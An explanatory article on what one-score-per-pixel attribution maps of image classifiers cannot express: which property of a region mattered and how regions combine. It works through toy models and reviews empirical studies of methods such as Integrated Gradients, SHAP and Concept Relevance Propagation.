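# What one-score-per-pixel explanations of image classifiers cannot express

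## What does a one-score-per-pixel explanation contain?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each label on a fixed list, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The network computes these numbers through a chain of arithmetic too long for anyone to follow by eye. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to explain single decisions by marking the parts of the picture that mattered. The usual result is an attribution map, which most of the literature calls a "saliency map". It is a heatmap that gives each pixel or small region one number, which readers take as the importance of that spot to the decision. People who build classifiers use these maps to look for faults, such as an X-ray classifier's reliance on a watermark, and some have proposed them as an aid for doctors. Researchers disagree about whether one number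 per pixel is enough for such work.

The *Saliency Maps* chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows a photograph of a dog guarding a copy of the book. VGG-16, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, labelled it "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. A heatmap made from the network's gradient highlights the dog and, oddly, some areas around the book. Readers will conclude that the dog led the network to "greyhound", and probably also that changing the dog would change the answer. Experts read the maps this way too. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes gradient maps as highlighting the regions that would most influence the output if changed, but warns that such a map is only local, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. Molnar also shows a heatmap of the photograph made with Grad-CAM,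 a method that works on the network's last convolutional layer, which marks only the book. He thinks this second map makes no sense, but he cannot show that it is wrong, because nobody knows which parts of the photograph VGG-16 used.

### How a map gets its numbers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define an attribution method as any function that takes a model $f$, a baseline $\mu$ and an input $x$ and returns one number for each of the input's $p$ features:

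$$\Phi(f,\mu,x) = (\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p).$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for the class of interest. The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, against which a method measures a feature's contribution, such as an all-black image, a blurred copy of the photograph or the whole training set. It defines what it means for a feature to be missing. Some methods don't use a baseline.

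Each pixel in a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, and each value gets its own score, so the three scores have to be merged into one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who introduced gradient maps for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), kept the largest of the three magnitudes and discarded the sign. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan combined the scores with their signs and, for a photograph of a retina, drew positive results in green and negative ones in red. Other researchers average the three magnitudes. Suppose a pixel has scores of +0.6 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue. The largest magnitude is 0.6, the signed sum is 0.1 and the average magnitude is about 0.37, so the same pixel can look bright or nearly dark depending on the method, and none of these results records how much each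 colour contributed. The sign can matter a good deal. In the retina picture, the inside of a lesion had negative scores and its rim had positive ones, a difference that disappears if the signs are discarded.

A toy classifier is enough to compare the main methods. Its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are the brightness of two patches, and its output is the smaller of the two, $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$, so the output is high only when both patches are bright. The input is $(1,3)$, which gives an output of 1, and the baseline is $(0,0)$, two black patches.

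The gradient method scores a feature by the slope of the output at the input itself:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Raising $x_1$ slightly raises the minimum by the same amount, so $\phi_1=1$.
Raising $x_2$ does nothing, so $\phi_2=0$.

Occlusion blanks out a region and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } j \text{ set to the baseline}).$$

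For the first patch, $\min(1,3)-\min(0,3)=1$.
For the second, $\min(1,3)-\min(1,0)=1$.

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_j = (x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

The line runs through the points $(\alpha,3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller coordinate and the gradient stays at $(1,0)$. This gives $\phi_1=(1-0)\times 1=1$ and $\phi_2=(3-0)\times 0=0$.

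Sundararajan and colleagues devised Integrated Gradients because a plain gradient can miss a feature entirely. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated Gradients gives the feature its full score of 1 because the path from 0 to 2 includes the interval where the function rises. The factor $(x_j-x'_j)$ gives any feature equal to its baseline value a score of zero, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline.

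SHAP starts from the baseline, adds the features of the real input one after another, and averages what feature $j$ contributes over all the orders in which it could arrive (its Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games):

$$\phi_j=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Big[f(x_{S\cup\{j\}},X_{\text{rest}})-f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\Big].$$

If patch 1 comes first, it adds $\min(1,0)-\min(0,0)=0$, and if it comes second, it adds $\min(1,3)-\min(0,3)=1$. The average is ½, and the same calculation for patch 2 also gives ½.

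| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Two other methods are also common. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the picture, fits a simple linear model to the outputs and uses that model's coefficients as scores. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting gradients.

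The last column of the table bears on completeness, the requirement that the scores sum to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

In the toy case the right-hand side is $1-0=1$. SHAP always meets the requirement, and Integrated Gradients meets it under mild smoothness conditions on the model. Occlusion does not meet it. The gradient's total of 1 matches only by coincidence, because at the input $(2,3)$ the gradient is still $(1,0)$ while the output is 2.

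Bilodeau and colleagues use "linearity" to mean that when features do not interact, so that $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$, each feature must get the score its own function would get alone. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same name for a related requirement, that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the weighted sum of their scores.) Completeness and linearity together determine every score in such a model. A function of one feature has only one score, which completeness fixes at $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}f_j(X_j)$, and linearity carries that score over to the sum. Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore give the same scores for an additive model when they use the same baseline. They give different scores for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ because its output depends on the two patches jointly, and the two requirements do not determine how to divide a joint effect.

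### Unfaithful, undefined, inexpressive

People who distrust attribution maps make three complaints that are easily confused. The map may be unfaithful, meaning that its scores are wrong about the network. It may be undefined, meaning that there is no agreed quantity the scores should measure. Or it may be inexpressive, meaning that even correct scores do not contain the answer the reader wants. The dispute over what one-score-per-pixel maps can express concerns the third complaint, but most experiments on maps bear on more than one.

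Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows what an ordinary network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish faults in the model, faults in the method and damage the test did to the picture. Their map of a cabbage butterfly marked pixels on the leaf. The method may have made an error, or the network may have learned to associate these butterflies with leaves.

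Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data and controlling how well it predicts the label. Before looking at the map, they test the trained network with the cue altered or removed to confirm that it relies on the cue. Kim and colleagues ran an early version in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), using pictures with captions and controlling the amount of noise in the captions. They showed 50 people maps from two methods and asked whether the caption or the object had mattered more to the network. People were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Some of the errors may have come from how people read the maps rather than from the scores themselves.

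Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used the same idea to test whether the features that maps highlight carry information about the target. In the confounded version of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs, they laid a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that the mark predicted "dog". In a balanced version half of each class had the mark, so it predicted nothing, and in a third version no picture had it. Networks trained on the confounded version relied on the watermark, and their AUROC (a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced test pictures. The maps barely reflected this reliance. Under all five attribution methods, pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the picture's average when the mark was present, however the network was trained. The presence of the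 mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative score, depending on the method, while training on confounded rather than balanced data explained 2% to 3%. A plain edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced images similar to the maps.

This is strong evidence against using such maps to find out what a network has learned, but weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the network's output. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse once half of the test pictures had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the mark did affect their outputs, and a correct map would give it some score. A network trained on the balanced pictures may also need the watermark's pixels to subtract the mark from the animal underneath, a possibility that Clark and colleagues discuss at length. They tested one type of network, left every method at its default settings and merged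 the colour channels by magnitude, which would hide any difference in sign. The experiment is informative because it includes the balanced version. If maps favour whatever is bright or sharp-edged, a conspicuous planted cue will make nearly any method look successful, unless there is a second network trained on pictures where the same cue does not predict the class.

Another complaint is that attribution is undefined, which would remain a problem even if every computation were exact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey and taxonomy, traces the differences between methods to five choices that users rarely see: what counts as the absence of a feature, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass backwards through the network. Its example is $f=x_1x_2$ at the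 input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives ½ to each feature. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Neither result is a mistake, because each compares the input with a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey also cite an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed, and that there is no true attribution to check either against. Sundararajan and colleagues had similarly conceded that, for the minimum function, a preference between their own result and the Shapley one was "somewhat subjective".

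In principle, researchers can resolve this ambiguity by stating the method, the baseline and the other choices that determine the score. Once these are fixed, the score is a definite number, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. However, reporting these choices does not expand what one score per pixel can express.

Two toy classifiers, the product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$, get the same scores at the input $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$. For both classifiers, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each patch a score of ½. But blanking out one patch lowers the product to 0 and the average only to ½. The map therefore doesn't show whether either patch would have been enough on its own. Computing the scores more accurately would not help, because they are already correct and fully specified.

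Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such maps leave out how the network uses the information in the places they mark. In her example, a picture's map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their own paper that they addressed neither the interactions between features nor the logic of the network, so readers are misled if they take a map to explain either.

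The map of the greyhound photograph leaves out three things. The first is which property of a region the network used. The map highlights the dog, but the network may have responded to its outline, coat or colour, and Alqaraawi and colleagues note in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that a general attribute such as colour cannot be assigned to individual pixels. The second is which relation between regions mattered, that is, whether the dog was enough on its own or only in combination with whatever the network found near the book. The third is what would happen if the image were different, for example if the dog were darker or the book were gone. Most people look to a map to answer this third question, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for complete and linear methods and reasonably rich models, the scores may do no better than random guessing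 at answering it.

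## Can the scores say which property of a region the model used?

When an attribution map highlights a region, the classifier may have used any of its properties, such as colour, shape, texture or sharpness, and one score per pixel cannot show which. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The map marks the bird's head, above all its black eye and a red stripe. The network may have used the stripe's colour, its shape or both, and the map fits all three possibilities. In another of the paper's examples, a network estimates the ages of people in three portraits, and the map marks the area around the eyes in each. A closer analysis suggested that the network had responded to large irides in a child,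 to eyebrows and more visible white of the eye in a young adult, and to wrinkles and tear sacs in a person it estimated to be over 60.

The objection recurs in *SketchXplain* (2026), which proposes sketches as a form of explanation and says in passing that maps direct a user's attention to regions but give no semantic context. Starting with models simple enough to check by hand helps show whether the fault lies in the scores or only in how people read them.

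### Two models and a red patch

Take a patch of four pure red pixels, each with R = 1, G = 0 and B = 0. Model A outputs the mean of the red values, and model B outputs the mean of the three values added together:

$$f_A=\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i,\qquad f_B=\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}(R_i+G_i+B_i).$$

Model A detects red, and Model B measures brightness regardless of colour. Both output 1 on the red patch and 0 on a black one.

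Both models are additive, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP both score each feature as its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel's red value scores ¼ × (1 − 0) = ¼ under either model. Its green and blue values score zero under model A because the model ignores them, and zero under model B because they equal the baseline. Every pixel therefore gets ¼ under both models, all of it from the red channel.

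Now recolour the patch pure green. Model A falls to 0 and model B stays at 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output on the red patch | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP, per pixel (R, G, B) | (¼, 0, 0) | (¼, 0, 0) |
| Gradient, per pixel (R, G, B) | (¼, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼) |
| Largest gradient across channels | ¼ | ¼ |
| Output on the green patch | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the scores match in every channel, so keeping the channels separate would not reveal the difference between the models. A reader who had all twelve numbers for model B would see nonzero scores only in the red channel and would probably conclude that redness mattered. The scores are also correct by the methods' own standards, because the red values supplied the whole output of both models. Occlusion doesn't distinguish the models either, since blanking a pixel to black lowers the output by ¼ in both.

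The per-channel gradient does distinguish the models, because it measures what would happen if the green value rose from zero. Keeping only the largest value across channels, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did in their original gradient maps, removes that difference. Adding the channels distinguishes the two models, giving ¼ for model A and ¾ for model B, but a model that outputs three times the mean of red would also get ¾.

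Even without any merging, the gradient succeeds here largely because of the example chosen. Colour has its own input values, so a method can score it separately, but roundness, stripes and blur are patterns across neighbouring pixels and have no input values of their own. The two toy models are also linear, so their slope at the red patch stays the same all the way to the green one. In a deep network, the slope describes only very small changes, and turning a red object green is a large change.

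### A dataset with separate controls for colour and shape

Checking a trained network in the same way requires images made for the purpose. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) presents Two4Two, a generator of synthetic images that lets experimenters change one property and leave the rest alone. Each image shows one of two abstract animals, Peeky or Stretchy, made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays extended at its end of the body, while the other slides along the spine, inwards for Peeky and outwards for Stretchy. A number between 0 and 1 sets the position of the sliding legs. Peekies take values up to 0.52 and Stretchies values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the animal cannot be identified from its legs.

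Other controls set the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture and position, and the background colour. The animal's colour and block shape occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues chose this overlap to challenge attribution maps, and they point out that it is common in real data, as with race and gender in photographs of faces.

They planted two biases in the training images, one in block shape and one in colour. When the legs clearly indicated a Peeky, the blocks were mostly cubic, and when they clearly indicated a Stretchy, the blocks were mostly round. In the ambiguous band, block shape was random, so it gave the network no information beyond what the legs provided. Colour was useful in that band because Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue, but it gradually became random as the legs became clearer. Background colour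 and posture had no connection to the class.

A network trained on data with a planted bias may not use that bias, so Sixt and colleagues measured what their trained network relied on. The network was 96.7% accurate on test images. They generated pairs of images that differed in a single attribute and compared the outputs. For each attribute, they recorded how often the predicted class flipped and how far the logit (the network's raw score, before conversion into a probability) typically moved. They also fitted a straight line from the change in the attribute to the change in the logit. The $R^2$ of that line is the share of the variation in the logit that it accounts for.

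| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

The flips and logit changes alone would be misleading. Rotating the animal changed the logit more than changing the shape of its blocks did, and flipped the class almost as often, although rotation was unrelated to the class. Rounder blocks tended to push the output towards one animal, while rotation pushed it in either direction at random. A measure that records only the size of an effect cannot distinguish the two, and many attribution maps discard the sign of their scores. The $R^2$ can also mislead, because it could be near zero for a property that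 mattered at both extremes but not in the middle.

An accurate map of such an image could separate the animal from the background. It might also mark the legs, but the two animals differ in where the legs lie relative to the spine, which is a spatial relation. Colour, block shape and bending would all fall on the animal's body, so one score per pixel would blend a consistent reliance on colour with the network's random reactions to bending. Sixt and colleagues did not test this with maps. Their 240-person user study covered counterfactual images and automatically discovered concepts, though one participant who saw highlighted regions complained that the reason "could be because of color, shape or rotation". Someone still has to compare maps with the dataset's known answers.

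### Tests with trained networks and human readers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared maps with planted signals, one of which was a property rather than an object. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a background blur to the training images of a single class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and counted how many the network then assigned to the class it marked. They classed a network as spurious if more than 85% of images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every class and signal.

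They then compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. Average similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across methods and tasks when the planted signal was the tag, but only from 0.13 to 0.35 when it was the blur. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not reliably show that a model relied on blur.

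For blur on the bone-age task, the results above range from 0.13 to 0.21, but another table in the same paper's appendix lists similarities to the ideal map of 0.49 to 0.92. This discrepancy makes the size of the gap between tag and blur uncertain, although the figures for the tag agree fairly well between tables.

The ideal map for blur marks the whole area behind the dog. A user who saw it would most likely conclude that the network recognised the scenery. The experiment measures whether a map marks the right place, so a perfect score would not show that a user could identify blur as the property that mattered.

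The maps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged images to normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, the maps still resembled the ideal map of the tag, with similarities from 0.41 to 0.81. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who did not know about possible spurious signals gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The median with maps was also 3 among participants who were told which signals to look for.

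Clark and colleagues ran the closest recent test of whether scores track a property with no location of its own. In a companion to their watermark experiment, they changed the lightness of whole images and encoded colour as hue, lightness and saturation, so that lightness had its own channel and could receive its own scores. They report that the result supports their conclusion from the watermark experiment, that scores barely reflect what the network has learned. A property's score may therefore not reflect how much the network relies on it, even when the property has its own channel.

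They also found that watermarks scored substantially lower when small numbers stood for bright pixels and large numbers for dark ones. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, this is partly because pixels with a value of zero score nothing, and under this encoding those pixels are white instead of black. The picture looks the same under either encoding, so a reader can't tell from the photograph how much of a bright score comes from the encoding.

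People who read a map may add to the problem by overlooking what it cannot mark. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants saw 12 similar examples: six where the network had found the animal, three where it had missed it and three where it had reported one that was not there. Half of the participants also saw maps of the examples made by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each layer, working backwards to the pixels. Independently of this, half saw the network's numerical scores for each label.

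Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into features a map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears and legs, and general attributes, such as colour, background and image quality. Features a map could mark made up 83.9% of answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who did not. For horses, people who saw maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often.

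This is good evidence that maps steer people's attention, but it does not show that they steer it wrongly. Nobody tested whether this network used colour or background, so the people who stopped mentioning them may have been right to. The figures are also shares of each person's answers, so naming more body parts lowers the share for colour even if the person has not forgotten about it. Alqaraawi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether maps draw people away from general attributes. They also counted fur and outline among the features a map could mark, so the study provides little evidence about confusion between texture and shape within the animal. People predicted the network's decisions correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without.

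In the caption experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, people reading maps did barely better than guessing, but this is weaker evidence on this point than it may appear. The pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on, since its accuracy should stay high only if it used the rest of the image. Participants then saw four pictures at a time, with maps made by Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

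The caption had its own strip of the image, so the two candidates hardly overlapped. One score per pixel can show that the strip mattered less than the rest. The near-chance result therefore suggests that the scores were inaccurate or that readers could not add them up by eye, and it is not proof that maps cannot express properties.

### A baseline that changes only the property in question

Defenders of attribution can reply that black was a poor baseline for the red-patch example, because it differs from red in brightness as well as colour. A green patch of equal total intensity differs from the red one only in colour. With green as the baseline, the red value of each pixel scores ¼ × (1 − 0) = ¼ under both models. The green value scores 0 under model A and ¼ × (0 − 1) = −¼ under model B. Adding the channels with their signs gives ¼ per pixel for model A and 0 for model B. These totals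 are correct, since replacing green with red raises model A's output by 1 and leaves model B's unchanged. The signs are needed because keeping the largest magnitude would give ¼ for both models.

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) produces such baselines for photographs. Its motivating example is a classifier of apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness may be a good reason to answer "apple", but not to prefer "apple" to "orange", because both fruits are round. With a black baseline, subtracting the map for "orange" from the map for "apple" does not remove the roundness. The network's score for "orange" is likely to stay near zero along the whole path from the black image to a photograph of an apple, so there is almost nothing to subtract.

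Their solution is to compare the apple with the most similar realistic orange. For an input $x$ and a target class $t$, they look for the image

$$B_t(x)=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\big(\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert-\log R(\tilde x)-\log S_t(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $R(\tilde x)$ is the probability that an image is realistic and $S_t(\tilde x)$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. The terms favour an image that stays close to the original, looks real and counts as an orange to the classifier. A generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, finds an approximate solution. Any method that takes a baseline can then use the result.

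Whether texture explains a model's choice also depends on the alternative class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) observes that a map marking a dog's fur may help explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". If the alternative isn't specified, the reader has to guess which choice the map explains.

The evidence for apples and oranges comes only from looking at the maps. With black, maximum-value or blurred baselines, the maps tended to mark the background or the edges of the fruit. With the generated baselines, they marked the whole fruit, which Shih and colleagues take as correct because apples and oranges differ in colour but share a shape. But they assumed that their classifier used colour, which they could have checked directly by recolouring some apples. The maps could equally reflect the texture of the peel, if the generated oranges also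 have the texture of orange peel.

Shih and colleagues also ran a quantitative test on images of objects pasted into scenes, where each combination of object and scene is a class. When two classes share the object but differ in the scene, the scene should score higher than the object. They divided the average score in the shared area by the average score in the area that differed, so lower is better. For these pairs, Integrated Gradients got 2.44 with a black baseline and 1.03 with a generated one. That is a large improvement, although a ratio above 1 means that the shared object still scored slightly higher than the scene. The test compares regions, so it cannot show whether the method separates properties within a region.

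This method depends on the generator changing only the right thing. Shih and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue at random. When they left out the term that keeps the baseline close to the original, the generator could turn a digit into a different digit of a different colour, and any resulting map would mix the two changes. The method also depends on using the classifier to train the generator. When they trained a generator separately, it produced similar-looking baselines, but the maps barely changed when they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, so those maps did not explain the classifier. They say good baselines are harder to obtain with many classes, few images per class or complicated pictures.

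Even with better generators, the scores alone would not show which property the model used. A method that meets completeness divides the difference between the classifier's output on the photograph and its output on the baseline among the pixels. If the two images differ only in colour, running the classifier on both already gives the effect of colour, without a map. The scores add where in the image that effect arose, but a reader learns that the property was colour by comparing the two images.

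### One map for each concept

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues proposed for the woodpecker, keeps the scores but produces several maps instead of one. It builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output back through the network to the pixels. At a chosen layer, Concept Relevance Propagation blocks every channel except one. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places. Only the share of the output that flows through the open channel reaches the pixels, which produces a map for that channel alone. The scores in this map add up to the channel's contribution to the decision.

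The map still does not show what the channel responds to. To find out, Achtibat and colleagues search other images for those in which the channel contributed most to the output, and show the user the relevant parts. They select by contribution because a channel can be highly active in an image without influencing the output much.

For the Northern Flicker, the method found channels that the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes", located at the head, and two "dots" channels on the torso. The example images for "red spot" were all red, which suggests that colour mattered. The dotted texture contributed most to the decision, although the single map had highlighted the head. This improves on one score per pixel because the user gets a candidate property, its location and its share of the output.

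However, the researchers chose the names themselves and describe them as subjective. If every example image for a channel shows a small, round, red mark, the channel may respond to redness, to roundness or to the combination, so the user still cannot tell which property the model used. The method works best when each channel responds to one property that people can recognise, which is not guaranteed.

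The explanation also depends on how a network arranges its calculation internally, even when its outputs are identical. Suppose model B computes the mean of red, green and blue in three separate internal channels and adds the results. On the red patch only the red channel is active, so the method assigns the entire output to it. It does the same for model A, and the example images would be red for both models, although model B would give the same output for an equally intense green patch. If model B instead had a single channel for total brightness, its example images would be bright ones of any colour, and a user could tell the two models apart. Finding out whether a concept is decisive requires an intervention. Achtibat and colleagues test a suspected artifact by switching off the channels most relevant to it and observing the effect on the prediction.

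Newer methods look for concepts as directions in the network's internal state, which may not match single channels. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) discovers concepts for each class without human labels and maps where each one appears and how it contributes to the prediction. It reports better results than existing methods on tests of faithfulness and concept quality. The user doesn't have to guess the right concept in advance, but the search must be able to find it. *ConEx* cuts images into segments and uses a masking step to reduce the noise this introduces. When Adebayo and colleagues examined an earlier method that takes its concepts from image segments, segmentation isolated the planted hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. They could not detect reliance on the blur even when they named it in advance and tested for it as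 a concept, though this did work for the tag and the stripes.

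## Can the scores show that a relation between regions mattered?

A classifier may also depend on how regions combine. To look at this without the complication of overlapping properties, take two pixels that can only be on (1) or off (0). Both are on in the input, and both are off in the baseline. Three simple classifiers combine them in different ways:

$$f_{\text{AND}}=x_1x_2,\qquad f_{\text{OR}}=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2,\qquad f_{\text{mean}}=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2).$$

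AND outputs 1 only when both pixels are on, OR outputs 1 when at least one is on, and the mean adds 0.5 for each pixel that is on. All three output 1 on the input, where both pixels are on, and 0 on the baseline, where both are off.

AND is the product and the mean is the average compared earlier, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave each patch ½ under both. OR gets the same scores. Under SHAP, pixel 1 adds 1 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second:

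$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

For Integrated Gradients, the path runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1-\alpha$:

$$\int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac12.$$

The two pixels play the same role in the formula, so pixel 2 also scores ½. Yet switching off one pixel leaves an output of 1 for OR, 0 for AND and ½ for the mean. Suppose pixel 1 stands for a lesion on an X-ray and pixel 2 for a hospital tag. An AND classifier would miss the lesion if the tag were gone, and an OR classifier would report disease on a healthy patient's X-ray that had the tag. These faults need different repairs, but the maps are identical, so they can't show which fault a classifier has.

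A detector of sameness is harder still. It outputs 1 when the two pixels match and 0 when they differ:

$$f_{\text{same}}=1-x_1-x_2+2x_1x_2.$$

With SHAP, pixel 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0 if it is changed from black to white first and raises it from 0 to 1 if it is changed second, so its score is $\tfrac12(-1+1)=0$. Its Integrated Gradients score is $\int_0^1(-1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha=0$. Pixel 2 also scores 0 with both methods. The map is blank, as it would be for a classifier that always output 1, even though changing either pixel changes the output to 0. Completeness requires the scores to sum to zero here because the output is 1 for two black pixels as well as for two white ones.

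This is partly due to the baseline. If SHAP uses all four on/off patterns in equal proportions as its baseline, the average output is ¼ for AND, ¾ for OR, and ½ for both the mean and the sameness detector. The gap between that average and the output of 1 is split evenly between the two pixels, so each pixel scores ⅜ for AND, ⅛ for OR, and ¼ for the mean and the sameness detector. AND and OR now have different maps, but the sameness detector and the mean still share one, even though switching off one pixel lowers the output to 0 for the sameness detector and ½ for the mean.

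The gradient and occlusion do separate the first three classifiers. At $(1,1)$ the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2=1$ for AND, $1-x_2=0$ for OR and ½ for the mean. Occlusion gives the same three scores, $1-0=1$, $1-1=0$ and $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. However, both methods give AND the same scores as the sameness detector and the plain sum $x_1+x_2-1$, in which the pixels do not interact.

| Classifier | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Gradient and occlusion | Output, one pixel off | Output, both off |
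| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| OR | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | ½ | 0 |
| Sameness | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2-1$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Occlusion correctly measures the effect of removing one pixel in every row, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing both. These are collisions between particular classifiers, so they prove less than the general limit that Bilodeau and colleagues established for complete and linear methods. They occur because describing how a classifier responds to two on/off pixels takes four outputs, while a map has only two scores. For $p$ pixels there are $2^p$ patterns and still only $p$ scores. Even a table restricted to pairs would be far larger than a map, since a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs.

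### The same parts in a different arrangement

In photographs, relations between regions are often spatial. *Position* (Tomaszewska and Biecek, 2024), which argues that explanations of vision models neglect context, gives the example of two pictures of the same two triangles, with a different angle between them in each. A network could correctly put the pictures in different classes because of the angle. The usual heatmaps would mark both triangles in both pictures, without showing that the angle mattered. Naming what each region contains would not show this either, because both pictures contain two triangles.

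An extension of an earlier scheme by Galleguillos and Belongie distinguishes several kinds of context. Semantic context concerns which things appear together. A blackboard makes a room with a chair more likely to be a classroom, and wheels attached to shoes make rollerblades. Scale context concerns size. A silver hoop photographed alone could be a ring or a bracelet. Spatial context covers the neighbourhood of an object and four relations between objects: distance, order, orientation, and whether one is inside the other. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a doctor, while a person touched only by the end of one is probably the patient. A train is entering a tunnel if its engine is between the carriages and the tunnel, and leaving if the carriages are between the engine and the tunnel.

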